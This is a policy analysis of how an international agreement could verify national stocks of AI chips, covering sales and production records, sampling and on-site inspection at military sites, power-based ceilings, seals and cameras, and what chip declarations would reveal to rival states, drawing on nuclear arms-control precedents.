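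Newer data change little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of which developers use the chips, but these also stop at December 2025. *Weekly*, a newsletter issue that draws on The New York Times, puts Chinese companies' total at roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The world total has probably grown a great deal since then. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

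Koopmanschap and Barten infer that, of the 4.5 million units Epoch AI did not trace to a named company, on the order of a million are truly unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weaker than it looks for state programs, because even the attributed units do not all have a known holder. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "China" means companies based there, as a group, not government ownership. The 1.12 million units in that category could therefore include an unidentified army cluster. The China figure also leaves out smuggled chips, so some of the 3.36 million units under "other owners" are probably in China too.

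The dataset would need other changes before inspectors could use it for a balance. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners but does not record which country the chips are in, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. It generally counts a sale when the maker delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and it omits unsold stock. *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent intervals, most of which span a factor of about two. Those intervals are narrow enough for comparing companies or countries, but far too wide to show that a register is complete. Inspectors would need the makers' own shipment records.

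### Would a classified program leave a trail?

Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs have probably obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is convincing as a claim about quantities, because a military that wants frontier chips depends on the same few factories as everyone else, and the companies that run those factories know how many chips they made. The argument is much less convincing about who ended up with the chips.

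Huawei is the best test case for these checks. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million logic dies to Huawei shell companies after US export controls had cut Huawei off. Officially, TSMC had made such chips for another Chinese firm, Sophgo. Reverse engineering exposed the deception by showing that they matched the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed the rules.

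If every one of those dies had become a working 910B, they would equal about 670,000 H100s by ChinaTalk's conversion rate. TSMC's production records would have included them all, but under the wrong customer. This error would have mattered little for a national balance as long as the records gave the right country. A shell company in a third country would cause a larger error because it would add the chips to that country's account and leave the real destination's total too low. Inspectors would then depend on the third country to notice that the chips had left.

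Buying through contractors is a milder form of the same problem. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its records may stop one or two steps before the final user. Suppose a defence contractor buys 12,000 chips, keeps 2,000 in its own data center and installs 10,000 at an intelligence site. The seller's records would show all 12,000 going to the contractor. The contractor could refuse to name its customer, but the state would still have to enter the other 10,000 chips on its register or explain the gap.

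Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check samples of sales data rather than complete records. Sampling works well against widespread falsification but poorly against a few large false entries. If 5 of 1,000 sales had gone to a secret program, a random check of 100 would include at least one of them only about 41 percent of the time. Each of the five might involve thousands of chips. Inspectors should therefore examine every large sale and sample only the small ones.

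Some AI chips never go through an ordinary sale, because Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips, called TPUs, have a combined capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. By the shortcut above, a hidden stock would have to reach about 1.4 million H100-equivalents before public data on TPUs reliably exposed it. China would therefore have good reason to demand counts from the packaging plants and from Google's partner Broadcom instead of relying on Google's word, even though the estimate does not suggest that such a stock exists.

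### When a state makes its own chips

The method is weakest where one government influences both the chip factories and the buyers. Imported chips leave records in at least two countries, but chips that a country makes for itself may leave records only in that country, where the government can order everyone involved to report the same false number.

China is the main case. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, measured by the chips' rated speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still think monitoring chip production is quite feasible. Monitoring production inside China would depend on access to factories that outsiders now know about mostly through estimates.

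ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000. The remaining 204,000 come from nine smaller makers that Epoch AI's sales data do not cover, including Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. ChinaTalk attributes the wide range mainly to doubts about how to convert Chinese chips into H100-equivalents, and partly to uncertainty about the number of units. Counting each chip model separately would remove the need for conversion.

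Legal imports are easier to estimate because the sellers are public companies. ChinaTalk puts them at 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. If the errors in the estimates of domestic production and legal imports are independent, the 90 percent range for their total is about 570,000 wide. A verifier with only these figures could miss a hidden stock of half a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the total. Smuggled chips would widen the range.

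Access to the factories would help, but a state-controlled factory could still under-report its output. The easiest figure to falsify is probably the yield, the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman report yields below 50 percent at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same generation of technology, though industry sources disagree about SMIC's exact figure. Suppose a plant makes 2.5 million dies and half of them work. By reporting a yield of 40 percent, it could declare a million good dies and hide 250,000, and its purchases of wafers and electricity would still look normal.

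Inspectors could prevent this by watching the final tests or by treating rejected dies as working ones until they are destroyed under supervision. Article V of the draft already applies that rule to broken chips. Rejected dies would be a minor matter at TSMC's yield, but at SMIC's they would outnumber the good ones, and inspectors would have to supervise their destruction continuously.

Baker considers other ways for a factory to cheat, such as running undeclared machines. He suggests checking the plant's layout against its declared design, monitoring what leaves the site and tracking purchases of equipment and materials. Tracking purchases is useful because China still depends on foreign companies for some chipmaking equipment, and their sales records could reveal a production line that the state had not declared. High-bandwidth memory provides a similar check while Chinese chipmakers still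 have to import it. Both checks will become less useful as China replaces foreign suppliers with its own.

If China refused inspectors access to SMIC's plants, Article VI would require those plants to stop making AI chips while monitored factories elsewhere continued. Beijing is unlikely to accept that rule unless its own inspectors can also count chips at TSMC's packaging lines and follow Google's TPUs to the data centers that receive them.

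## Verifying the count at military and intelligence sites

Production and sales records can give a country's total, but they cannot show whether an air base that declares 3,000 H100s has 3,000, 2,000 or 5,000. Inspectors have to check the number at the base, where their hosts will want to show them as little as possible.

An error in either direction can hide a violation. If the base has fewer chips than it declares, the missing ones may be at a secret site, and the national total will still balance because the register includes them. If the base has more, the surplus could be training a prohibited model. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that the declared chips are present and that there are no others. The second task is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can easily show that something exists, but showing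 that something does not exist may take an exhaustive search.

### Sampling the declared chips

Inspectors can draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips instead of looking at all 3,000. If 5 percent of the entries are false, each check has a 95 percent chance of missing the fraud, and the chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.95^n. For 59 checks that is just under 5 percent, so inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The same number of checks would work about as well at a site with 300,000 chips.

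Inspectors need more checks to have the same chance of detecting a smaller fraud, 299 if 1 percent of entries are false and nearly 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. A state could also concentrate the fraud in one place. If it declares 60,000 chips at 20 bases and leaves one base empty, inspectors who visit five bases at random have only a one in four chance of picking the empty one, however many chips they check at the others. Inspectors therefore need to visit every declared base at least once.

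Sampling also assumes that inspectors can recognise a genuine chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers will not stop a determined cheat, and a recent smuggling case supports them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle servers to China and set up non-working replicas for inspectors to find. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. The replicas allegedly had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and a government could probably make better ones.

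Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. For more certainty, inspectors can verify a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. They send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and they check the signature. H100s already have such a key. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can protect their keys from the most capable states, and a state that extracted a key could use it to pass off another device as the chip. Harack and colleagues mention a cheaper method, in which inspectors would photograph the random pattern of adhesive glitter on a chip and compare it at the next visit. A match would only show that the object is the same one as last time, so inspectors would have to identify it correctly at the start.

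The host state could also bring chips to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. At an air base, staff could bring the selected chips to a room by the gate, so the inspectors would never enter the computer hall. The deadline would have to be much shorter, though. Two days may be enough to show that a chip is in the right country, but it would also let a state fetch the chip from a secret site a few hundred kilometres away.

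The base's 3,000 chips would fill 375 eight-chip servers, so removing a sample of 59 chips could put up to 59 servers, or about 16 percent of the site, out of use. Some armed forces may also refuse to let hardware that has handled classified data leave the building. Remote checks would avoid both problems, but the leading method needs an outside network connection, which classified sites often do not have. It estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip responds to a message from a known server.

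### Why a sample misses extra chips

Sampling from the register cannot find chips that are not on it. If the base declares 3,000 chips but holds 3,600, all 59 checks will still pass.

Inspectors can reverse the procedure by choosing random positions in the racks and looking up the chips they find there. If 600 of 3,600 chips were unlisted, one position in six would expose the fraud, and 17 checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. This works only if inspectors can choose from every rack in every room, because a state that wanted to hide 600 chips would put them in a room inspectors couldn't enter.

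Inspecting rooms at random helps little. If one of 40 rooms holds the extra chips, inspectors who enter ten rooms have a 25 percent chance of finding it. They would have to enter 38 for a 95 percent chance. The alternatives are to monitor what enters the site or to limit how many chips it can run.

### The perimeter and the gates

The main precedent for gate monitoring is again the INF Treaty. It let up to 30 American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors live beside an American plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted intercontinental missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans checked vehicles leaving the plant but could not enter the production halls. Harack and colleagues note that work on the necessary equipment began years before the two countries signed the treaty. Work on scanners that recognise AI servers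 would need to start similarly early.

Gate monitoring gives inspectors a running total. If the base starts with 3,000 chips, receives 80 and sends away 30, it should have 3,050. The total is accurate only if the opening count was, because chips already in a locked room on the first day never pass the gate.

A chip is much easier to smuggle than a missile, but a working cluster is bulky. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and 600 extra chips would need 75 such servers. If the servers arrived in three trucks, inspectors who searched one truck in ten at random would have only a 27 percent chance of catching the shipment. Inspectors should therefore scan every truck. Smugglers would then have to carry the parts in by hand. At two chips a trip, 600 chips would take 300 trips, and even a bag search that caught one trip in a hundred would have a 95 percent chance of catching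 at least one. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras data centers already have are probably good enough, provided both sides can monitor them.

A military base may refuse to let foreigners scan every truck, since many will carry weapons or other secret equipment. The monitored boundary could instead run around the computer hall, which receives far fewer deliveries. This is easiest if the hall contains little besides AI chips. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues ask states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, and cite a START I rule that kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure apart from military hardware and other sensitive assets. Some armed forces would have to build new halls to follow this advice.

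### A ceiling from power and heat

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run at once. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts (MW) as enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt (kW) each. By that measure, a site with a 5 MW supply can run at most about 5,000. If it declares 3,000, it could be secretly running about 2,000 more.

The 1 kW figure is uncertain. Scher and colleagues give 700 watts for the H100 chip alone, while Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Five megawatts would run about 3,800 chips at 1.3 kW or about 7,100 at 700 watts. Inspectors who want a firm upper limit on the number of chips should assume the lowest power per chip that a cheating site could achieve, even if honest sites use more.

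Inspectors can reduce the number of chips a site could run by limiting its power supply. A state that declares 3,000 H100s at 1.3 kW each needs 3.9 MW to run them. If inspectors sealed a circuit breaker at that level, the most chips the site could run at 1 kW each would fall from 5,000 to 3,900.

More efficient chips raise the ceiling again. Scher and Thiergart report that computing performance per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The table shows how a 5 MW site would change if the state keeps installing newer chips that improve at that rate. It again assumes about 10^15 useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

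| Years of chip progress | Power per H100-equivalent | Most that 5 MW can run | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 kW | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.63 kW | 8,000 | 1.4 days | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.39 kW | 12,800 | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 0.24 kW | 20,500 | 14 hours | 1.5 years |

Inspectors would have to recalculate the ceiling whenever a more efficient chip came on the market, even if the site's operators claimed to have only older chips. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient chips, partly because such chips make a data center easier to conceal. If that restriction held, the ceiling would rise more slowly.

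The power calculation misses idle chips. A 5 MW site could run 5,000 H100s and keep another 10,000 in crates, where the meter would not register them. The crated chips could not train anything, but the state could move them to a site with more power. Owners can also run chips below full speed, which usually gets more work out of each watt. The power ceiling therefore limits computing at one site, but inspectors still need gate checks or a search to put an upper limit on how many chips it holds.

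A power meter at the entrance to a large base would be nearly useless. If the base normally draws 50 MW and inspectors can account for that draw only to within 10 percent, the unexplained 5 MW could supply 5,000 H100s. The computer hall needs its own meter. Even there, Scher and Thiergart expect power accounting to be difficult if a data center mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other processors.

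A military could also generate electricity that bypasses the meter. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Inspectors can guard against this by also measuring heat, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. To remove 5 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius, a cooling system has to pump about 120 litres a second. If the flow and temperature show 7 MW of heat leaving a hall whose meter reads 5 MW, the hall has another source of power. The comparison fails if the extra chips have a separate cooling system that inspectors do not know about.

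Armed forces may object less to power measurements than to visits. Inspectors could take the measurements from outside the data hall, and Harack and colleagues think coarse power figures reveal very little about what the chips are computing.

### Seals and cameras between visits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Seals and cameras can cover the time between visits. After counting the chips in a server, inspectors close it with a seal that nobody can remove without visible damage. On the next visit, they check the seals and recount the chips only in servers that someone has opened.

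The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. Nuclear material can often stay in a sealed container for years, whereas computer servers need repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a base with 3,000 chips would replace one roughly every month. Staff would probably also have to open servers to fix faulty cables and power supplies. An inspector has to attend each repair, or a camera has to record it.

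Cameras can face the racks and doors, away from screens, to record anyone who adds or removes equipment. The main danger is faked footage. Avellar and Grunewald warn that software can now generate a convincing video feed in real time. They suggest cameras that sign their footage with a built-in cryptographic key, with each camera in view of at least one other. Laser scanners could cover the same area, so a cheat would have to fool several systems at once. An intelligence service is unlikely to allow live video to leave its building, but it might accept cameras that store signed footage for inspectors to watch on site.

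Seals and cameras help maintain a count after inspectors leave, but they cannot correct errors in the original count. If inspectors missed chips in a locked room on the first visit, intact seals everywhere else would only make the false total look more reliable.

### Managed access with covered equipment

Managed access is inspection under rules that let inspectors confirm an agreed fact without seeing secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used it to count nuclear warheads. START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check up to ten times a year that a missile carried no more than that number.

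New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead but used actual numbers for missiles. At the start of a visit, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front section with covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

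These were small samples. If 5 percent of missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random checks a year would have had only a 40 percent chance of finding one within a year, and a 92 percent chance within five years. Chip inspectors could do better because they could check 59 chips in a single visit. They would also depend on visits continuing. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

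During a chip count, hosts could cover screens, cable labels and unrelated equipment but leave the servers and their serial numbers in view. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lists similar measures for sensitive sites, including covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose which buildings to enter. Harack and colleagues think an inspector using only human senses would be very unlikely to learn highly sensitive information in a data center, beyond the layout, hardware and connections they came to check.

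A cover large enough to hide a secret radar component can also hide a rack of AI chips. New START's covers worked because each one fitted over a single warhead. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes weighed and measured objects they were not allowed to see, and chip inspectors could similarly check the power supply to a closed room. A room with only a 10 kW supply can run about ten H100-equivalents. It could still contain crates of idle chips, so inspectors would also need to check its size and doors, or seal it. Harack and colleagues note that negotiators would still have to devise technical equivalents of nuclear shrouding and weighing.

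The least intrusive time for a complete search is before a new hall opens. Inspectors could go through every room while the racks are empty, watch the chips arrive and seal the servers before classified work begins. Later visits could then be short. Existing halls would need one full search, which is likely to be the hardest visit for a military to accept. Negotiating the details would take a long time, since START I's verification protocol ran to 500 pages, according to Harack and colleagues. It was still workable, and Scher and colleagues report hundreds of on-site inspections in the treaty's first few years.

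### Two sets of site measures

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the plans by Baker et al. and Harack et al. both include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on or near the chips, and challenge inspections. The plans differ in how much they rely on people.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | Chip security features, network taps, and sensors such as power meters | Purpose-built verification hardware and a data center that both sides trust |
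| Role of people | Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of checking | Inspectors for an initial full check, repairs, challenges and random visits |
| Size of activity covered | Thousands of chips used for months | Small data centers as well as large ones |
| Readiness | Staff-based checks soonest; devices need more research | A few years of serious work |

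Most of the equipment in both plans is for checking what chips do rather than counting them. Of the devices that Baker and colleagues propose, power meters are the most useful for a count. The group also proposes tamper-proof server enclosures, which would work like stronger seals, but engineers still have to design and manufacture suitable ones.

Whistleblowers and interviews could help too, since the technicians who install racks know how many there are. Baker and colleagues value these methods because they need little new technology, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical because they expect a state with much at stake to keep witnesses away from interviewers or employ only people it trusts. That objection is strongest at an intelligence site, where the staff are few and carefully vetted.

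The plan by Harack and colleagues therefore seems better suited to defence sites. It also covers small clusters, as a limit of 10^24 FLOP requires. Its main constraint is labour. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect all the world's AI chips both fully and often, so they would do one thorough check and then reinspect only small portions.

They also raise the possibility of monitoring military chips with special hardware that would report on them while obscuring their exact location. A known institution would take responsibility for the chips. This could confirm that the declared chips exist, but it could not rule out undeclared chips in the same building, because inspectors cannot watch the gates or measure the power use of a building they cannot find.

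### Lighter access for sensitive sites

Article VII(5) of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows the inspectorate to treat sites differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. More sensitive facilities might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for visits. Scher and colleagues included this because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, some of which may have nothing to do with AI. These sites would still have to show that they were not carrying out dangerous AI work.

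Scher and colleagues reasonably worry that states could see different procedures as unfair, making the agreement less viable. If one country kept 5 percent of its chips at defence sites and another kept 40 percent, the second would face lighter inspection for eight times as large a share of its computing power. Either could gain by relabelling a commercial data centre as a military one. Smaller states might also suspect favouritism, since the United States and China would each have a veto over the inspectorate's decisions.

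Scher and colleagues think that current remote-monitoring technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners bypass it. The estimate they consider most relevant is that secure on-chip methods need two to five more years of development. Article VII(5) would therefore rely most heavily on automation at the sites whose owners are best able to defeat it. Another paragraph of the same article requires chips to stay switched off if the inspectorate cannot get sufficient assurance about their use. Read strictly, the draft could force an intelligence agency to either admit inspectors or shut down its cluster.

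For the count alone, negotiators could reduce the unfairness by setting the same standard of accuracy everywhere and letting each site choose how to meet it. They might require a 95 percent chance of detecting 500 extra chips. A cloud company would probably find it cheapest to let inspectors walk through every room. An intelligence agency could put its chips in a separate hall, accept one full search before the hall opened, and then let inspectors watch the door and read the power meter from outside.

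## What a chip declaration reveals to rivals

Covers, seals and outside measurements help a defence site conceal how it uses its chips, but they don't protect the register entries, which a state hands over before any inspector arrives. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. A defence ministry will want to know how much a rival could learn from the entries alone.

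### What one site's entries give away

Suppose an army declares 20,000 H100s at one of its bases and, 90 days later, 26,000. At about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, the first 20,000 could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. This gives a rival a rough upper limit on the computation used to train any model there during those 90 days. At the 2025 price, the 6,000 new chips cost nearly $190 million, which gives the rival a clue to the army's budget. The other entries in the draft treaty's register would also help the rival.

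| Register entry | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The largest model the site could train, or roughly how many users it could serve |
| Change since the last update | Spending and rate of growth |
| Chip type | The supplier, and roughly when the army bought the chips |
| Links between chips | Whether the site suits training or only inference |
| Location | Which service probably runs the site, where its electricity comes from and how to attack it |

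Even if the register left out owners' names, rivals could tell who owns a cluster if it was inside an army base. A rival that saw the 14-day notice of a chip transfer would also know when a shipment was about to leave for the base and could try to tamper with it on the way.

A low chip count can be as sensitive as a high one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections in 1932 because it feared they would reveal dangerously low stocks of war material. The shortage, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An army with 2,000 AI chips would have the same reasons to hide its count if its allies and enemies assumed it had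 50,000.

### How harmless entries add up to a secret

Leaving military sites out of the published figures may not keep their chip total secret. If production and trade records show that a country holds 1,030,000 chips, and its companies hold 970,000, a rival can subtract and conclude that the government has about 60,000. This estimate would miss chips the army rents from a cloud company.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how precise the records are. The rival would learn little if the national total had a standard error of 5 percent, or about 50,000 chips, but at 0.2 percent it would know the government's holdings to within a few thousand. Records precise enough to reveal a hidden stock of chips can therefore also reveal the size of a lawful military stock.

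American nuclear officials faced this problem in the 1950s. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) quotes a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear weapons program. Some production and shipping records covered such small quantities that staff treated them as unclassified, but anyone who collected enough of them could calculate a sensitive total. The commission responded by classifying enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

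Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, thinks that protecting a secret requires classifying at least some of its pieces. If every piece is open, an adversary can collect them too, so classifying only the finished collection achieves nothing. This rule is awkward for chip accounting because inspectors need the shipping records it would keep secret. A state could show inspectors the records in confidence, but a rival with access to them could still use subtraction to work out what the state was hiding.

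Rounding the figures would reveal less to rivals but somewhat weaken verification. If states rounded each site's count to the nearest 5,000 chips, a site could hold almost 2,500 more than it declared. That many H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than five days.

Counting all advanced AI chips, whoever owns them, at least does not require countries to declare a separate military total. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests tracking how much computing power each country uses for military AI. That would give rivals a figure they would otherwise have to estimate.

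### Who could authorise disclosure

In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets rules for classifying information. The government must own or control the information, and an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans and operations, intelligence activities, or the capabilities or vulnerabilities of installations that matter for national security. The order does not mention AI chips, but the size and location of a military cluster would easily qualify. The same details about a company's own data center usually would not, because the government does not control them.

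The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that no single item reveals. Quist would object, but under this rule a national chip register could be secret even if most of its entries were not. Officials may not classify information merely to prevent embarrassment, so a defence department with an unexpectedly small stock of chips would have to argue that disclosure would weaken the country's security to keep that secret.

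The official who classified the information, that official's successor, or a supervisor with the right authority can declassify it. Military and intelligence clusters belong to several agencies, so a complete declaration would probably need a decision by the president. A treaty would not require full declassification, since other governments could receive the figures without the public seeing them.

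American law would protect what other countries declared. The US executive order on classified information presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security, and it requires at least as much protection as that government requires. American officials would therefore have to keep China's entries from the public, but the rule would not stop American intelligence agencies from studying them.

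China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers national defence and the activities of the armed forces. Its 2024 revision also requires government bodies to protect data that become secret when combined, so Beijing could object to a register for much the same reasons as Washington. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes their detailed secrecy rules. A civilian ministry that negotiated a chip agreement probably could not release military figures without the commission's consent.

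### START's confidential exchange

Baker argues that governments have already accepted disclosures at least as sensitive as chip declarations. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

For START I, the United States and the Soviet Union shared site coordinates and diagrams under rules that a chip agreement could copy. The United States did not normally classify the coordinates of its own facilities, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep its sensitive sites from the public. The two governments therefore kept their agreement on this information secret, according to the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* (available from the Federation of American Scientists). The US Secretary of State and the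 Soviet foreign minister signed the agreement, and the Senate received the text with a classified analysis.

START also gave locations less precisely than the earlier INF Treaty, which had listed some sites to the nearest second, or about 30 metres of latitude. Under START, the parties generally gave coordinates only to the nearest minute, or roughly one nautical mile, because the Soviets feared that more precise coordinates would have military value, according to FAS's commentary on the treaty's data rules.

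New START, which expired in February 2026, made a similar distinction. *Where is the New START data* (2011) points out that each side could publish data on its own forces, but neither could release coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams unless both agreed.

This confidentiality kept the locations from the public and third countries, but the other superpower still had them. A Chinese general would probably worry much more about American military planners than about the public. Rounding the locations would not help much either, because analysts could search a square mile of satellite images for a large data center. It might hide an underground hall or a small cluster in an ordinary office block.

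Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join a chip agreement, and a list that dozens of governments can read is more likely to leak than one shared by two. Negotiators could restrict the most sensitive entries to a few governments or seal them cryptographically.

### Why transparency can prevent agreement

An arms control agreement could save both sides the cost of arming, and a state can prove that it is complying by opening enough of its territory to inspection. But the same openness may help the other side win a war. Coe and Vaynman think this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare.

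Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, this requires:

**[p + d(1 − p)] × L ≥ p × G − c**

Here, *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *L* is what the cheat loses when the agreement collapses, *G* is the gain from success and *c* is the cost of trying. In the model, the other side finds out once the arming succeeds, so the cheat loses *L* in that case too.

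For example, if *p* is 10 percent, *L* is 2, *G* is 12 and *c* is 0.1, monitors have to detect at least half of the unfinished attempts. If *p* rises to 15 percent and nothing else changes, they have to detect at least 82 percent. Better training algorithms could raise *p* in this way during a halt, because a hidden cluster would need less time to produce a dangerous model.

Security concerns limit how much monitoring a state can allow. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If a state can safely allow only enough access for a 70 percent chance of detection, but its rival needs 82 percent, no level of monitoring will satisfy both. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

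Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows how destructive the conflict between inspections and state security can be. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, especially at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office had concealed weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refuses to list an intelligence agency's chips could face the same suspicion, whether it is hiding a prohibited training run or something unrelated.

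The INF Treaty is a more hopeful case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. Agreement became possible after negotiators limited access and American experts devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. A chip register can likewise reveal less than open inspection, since it can leave out most of what a state wants to hide at a defence site.

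The arms races in these cases and the others Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is clearly common. It is harder to say how often it was decisive, because distrust and domestic politics also affected the negotiations.

### Military chips look like civilian chips

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. If the two uses look alike, monitors have to inspect more closely to find a violation. Close inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when armed forces and companies use the technology for many purposes.

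| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian and military versions look different** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Modest prospects if monitoring stays limited, as with warships |
| **Civilian and military versions look alike** | Modest prospects with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone", as with drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970 |

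Across 24 technologies, Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements in the dead zone. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States refused to limit the shuttle but struggled to offer a way to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the information inspections disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

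Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same zone, and AI chips seem to belong there too. An army can plan supply routes on the same H100s that a company uses to run a chatbot. To count only the chips in military use, monitors would have to inspect nearly every large data center and find out who was using it.

Counting all chips, whoever owns them, avoids the need to distinguish state chips from private ones. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles so that nobody had to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one, but the economic loss might have been too great. A halt that applies to every owner works the same way at a lower economic cost, because companies can continue to run existing models.

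Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI therefore applies only partly to a chip count. Their dataset leaves out components such as microprocessors, and their argument about AI concerns access to algorithms and the inner workings of systems. Inspectors can count hardware without that access. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, but that would come too late to stop a state from training a dangerous model.

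The objection about disclosure is harder to answer. A register that covers every owner makes military chips easier to count, but it requires more owners to give up secrets. Rivals learn about companies as well as armies, including how much computing capacity each company has and how fast that capacity is growing.

Disclosure can also make the disclosing state safer. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. A verified count of 60,000 military chips could similarly reassure a rival that had feared 600,000.

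### Declared sites as targets

The fear of attack is harder to dispel. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Easy access to the bases might have given the United States useful targeting information. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that Iran had declared to the IAEA. Foreign intelligence services already knew about the main sites, so the attacks do not show that the declarations helped the attackers, but other governments will remember that declaring a site did not protect it.

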